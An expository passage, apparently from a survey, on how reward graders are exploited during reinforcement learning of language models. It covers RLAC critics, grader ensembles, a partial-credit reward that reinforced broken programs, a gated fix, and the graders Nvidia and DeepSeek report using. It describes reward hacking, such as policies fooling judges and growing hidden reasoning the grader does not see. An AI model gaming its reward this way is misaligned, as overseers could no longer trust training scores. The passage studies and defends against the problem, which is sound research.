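REFORM repairs a grader before training the policy. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead updates a critic throughout training. In its test on short biographies, the policy writes several biographies of a person, and the critic reads each one and names a fact that is probably wrong. An external tool, FactScore, checks the fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Both models then train with DPO.

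The researchers compared this with checking every fact and with a fixed reward model, ArmoRM. The table gives the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies of 50 new people, and the number of lookups during training.

| Source of reward | 4B policy, correct facts | 4B policy, lookups | 8B policy, correct facts | 8B policy, lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | | 65.3% | |
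| ArmoRM | 67.7% | 0 | 72.3% | 0 |
| Every fact checked | 77.5% | 341,657 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 81.7% | 48,000 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic produced more accurate biographies with about a sixth to a seventh of the lookups, though the critic also has to be trained. ArmoRM did much worse. Training the 8B policy with it lowered the share of correct facts in four-sentence biographies from 69.6% to 65.4%.

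The critic in RLAC gains nothing from persuasive writing, unlike the critic in the debate experiments, because a lookup decides whether it is right. This protection depends on having such a lookup. FactScore also measured the final results, so they don't show whether the policies learned to exploit errors in FactScore.

### Combining several scores

Using several graders is one of the oldest defences against overoptimization. If three graders give an answer 8, 7 and 3, a developer can use the lowest score, so that an exploit has to fool all three. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that this kind of cautious scoring reduced overoptimization in a synthetic experiment like that of Gao and colleagues. But in the title of another 2023 paper, Eisenstein and colleagues wrote that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

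Ensembles of small graders are cheap, at about $75 for five 4B graders by the estimate above. But Zhou's results support the less optimistic view of them, because a strict ensemble of graders from three model families still accepted most of the policy's wrong answers.

#### How partial credit rewards broken answers

Developers also combine scores of different kinds, often by adding them. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, describe a problem with this. They trained a 4B policy to write small programs for other models to use, each with a description of how to call it. In an early version, the reward was

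r = format + tests + 0.5 × judge,

where a hard check supplied the first term, the share of test questions answered correctly supplied the second, and a prompted 30B judge supplied the third. If the description named a function that didn't exist in the program, the program was unusable and the first two terms were zero. The judge's scoring rule only halved its score for the same fault.

If the judge's score is 0.4 after halving, the broken program earns 0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Whether GRPO reinforces it depends on the other programs in its group. If most of them work, 0.2 is well below average and training makes the broken program less likely. But if all four programs in a group are broken and earn 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The first two then get advantages of +1, so training reinforces them because they score higher than the other broken programs.

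The remedy is to let the hard check act as a gate:

r = g × (format + tests + 0.5 × judge),

where g is 1 if the program passes the hard check and 0 if it fails. All four broken programs now earn zero and training ignores the group. The judge's score still helps to rank the programs that pass.

The training run is less convincing than the arithmetic. The share of programs that failed the hard check jumped from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the check and the judge. But they report that the system discarded failed programs before the judge scored them, so those programs couldn't have earned the 0.2. The judge may still have contributed by rewarding a style with many helper functions, which made naming errors more likely. Just before the jump, the researchers had also replaced the model that ran the test questions, although they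 found that it still worked.

In the final system, accuracy on new kinds of task was 78.3% with a judge and 67.8% without one, so dropping the judge isn't a better solution.

A gate accepts an answer only if both graders do, so a policy has to fool both. With Huang and colleagues' hybrid math checker, the policy only had to fool the language model. But a gate also discards every good answer that the hard check wrongly rejects. It therefore works better when the hard check tests whether a function exists than when it applies rules that miss correct answers in unexpected forms.

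### Which graders developers report using

Developers of open-weight models generally use programs to score whatever a program can check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that rule-based scoring is hard to manipulate. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate verifiers for math, code and instruction following, along with two for general quality.

For open-ended answers, Nvidia and DeepSeek have moved from graders that output only a number to graders that reason first. *Llama-Nemotron* (May 2025) describes training a 49B policy against a fine-tuned 70B reward model. By December, Nvidia had switched to a generative grader for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, using reinforcement learning on human preferences and synthetic safety data to fine-tune Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model. Nvidia's reason was that generative graders generalize better than scalar ones, which reduces the risk of reward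 hacking.

The developers still had to control length because the policy's answers quickly grew longer during training, mostly in the private reasoning that the grader didn't see. They added a bonus for answers that were shorter than others in the same group, which cut length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) both describe graders trained from the same 235B model. The Nemotron 3 Super grader also follows written principles, which let the developers guide the policy on subjects such as safety. The developers used this grader throughout reinforcement learning instead of only in a separate stage.

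These graders are both large and fine-tuned, a combination that few of the controlled experiments cover. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia also prompted a general model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B, for the narrower job of judging answers to questions about several long documents. Nvidia did not report fine-tuning the model for that task.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a reward model trained from the policy's earlier checkpoints on preferences that included the reasoning behind each score, which was meant to reduce reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's developers dropped scalar reward models and had the policy grade answers against rubrics, using reinforcement learning to improve its grading and its answers together. They report that this makes the scores robust and requires few human labels, because the model can apply its own reasoning when it grades.

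A grader that trains with the policy can't fall behind it, but the two may share blind spots, as Zhou's policies and judges did. DeepSeek's method also trains the model to grade, using some human labels, which may correct errors that Zhou's frozen judges kept.
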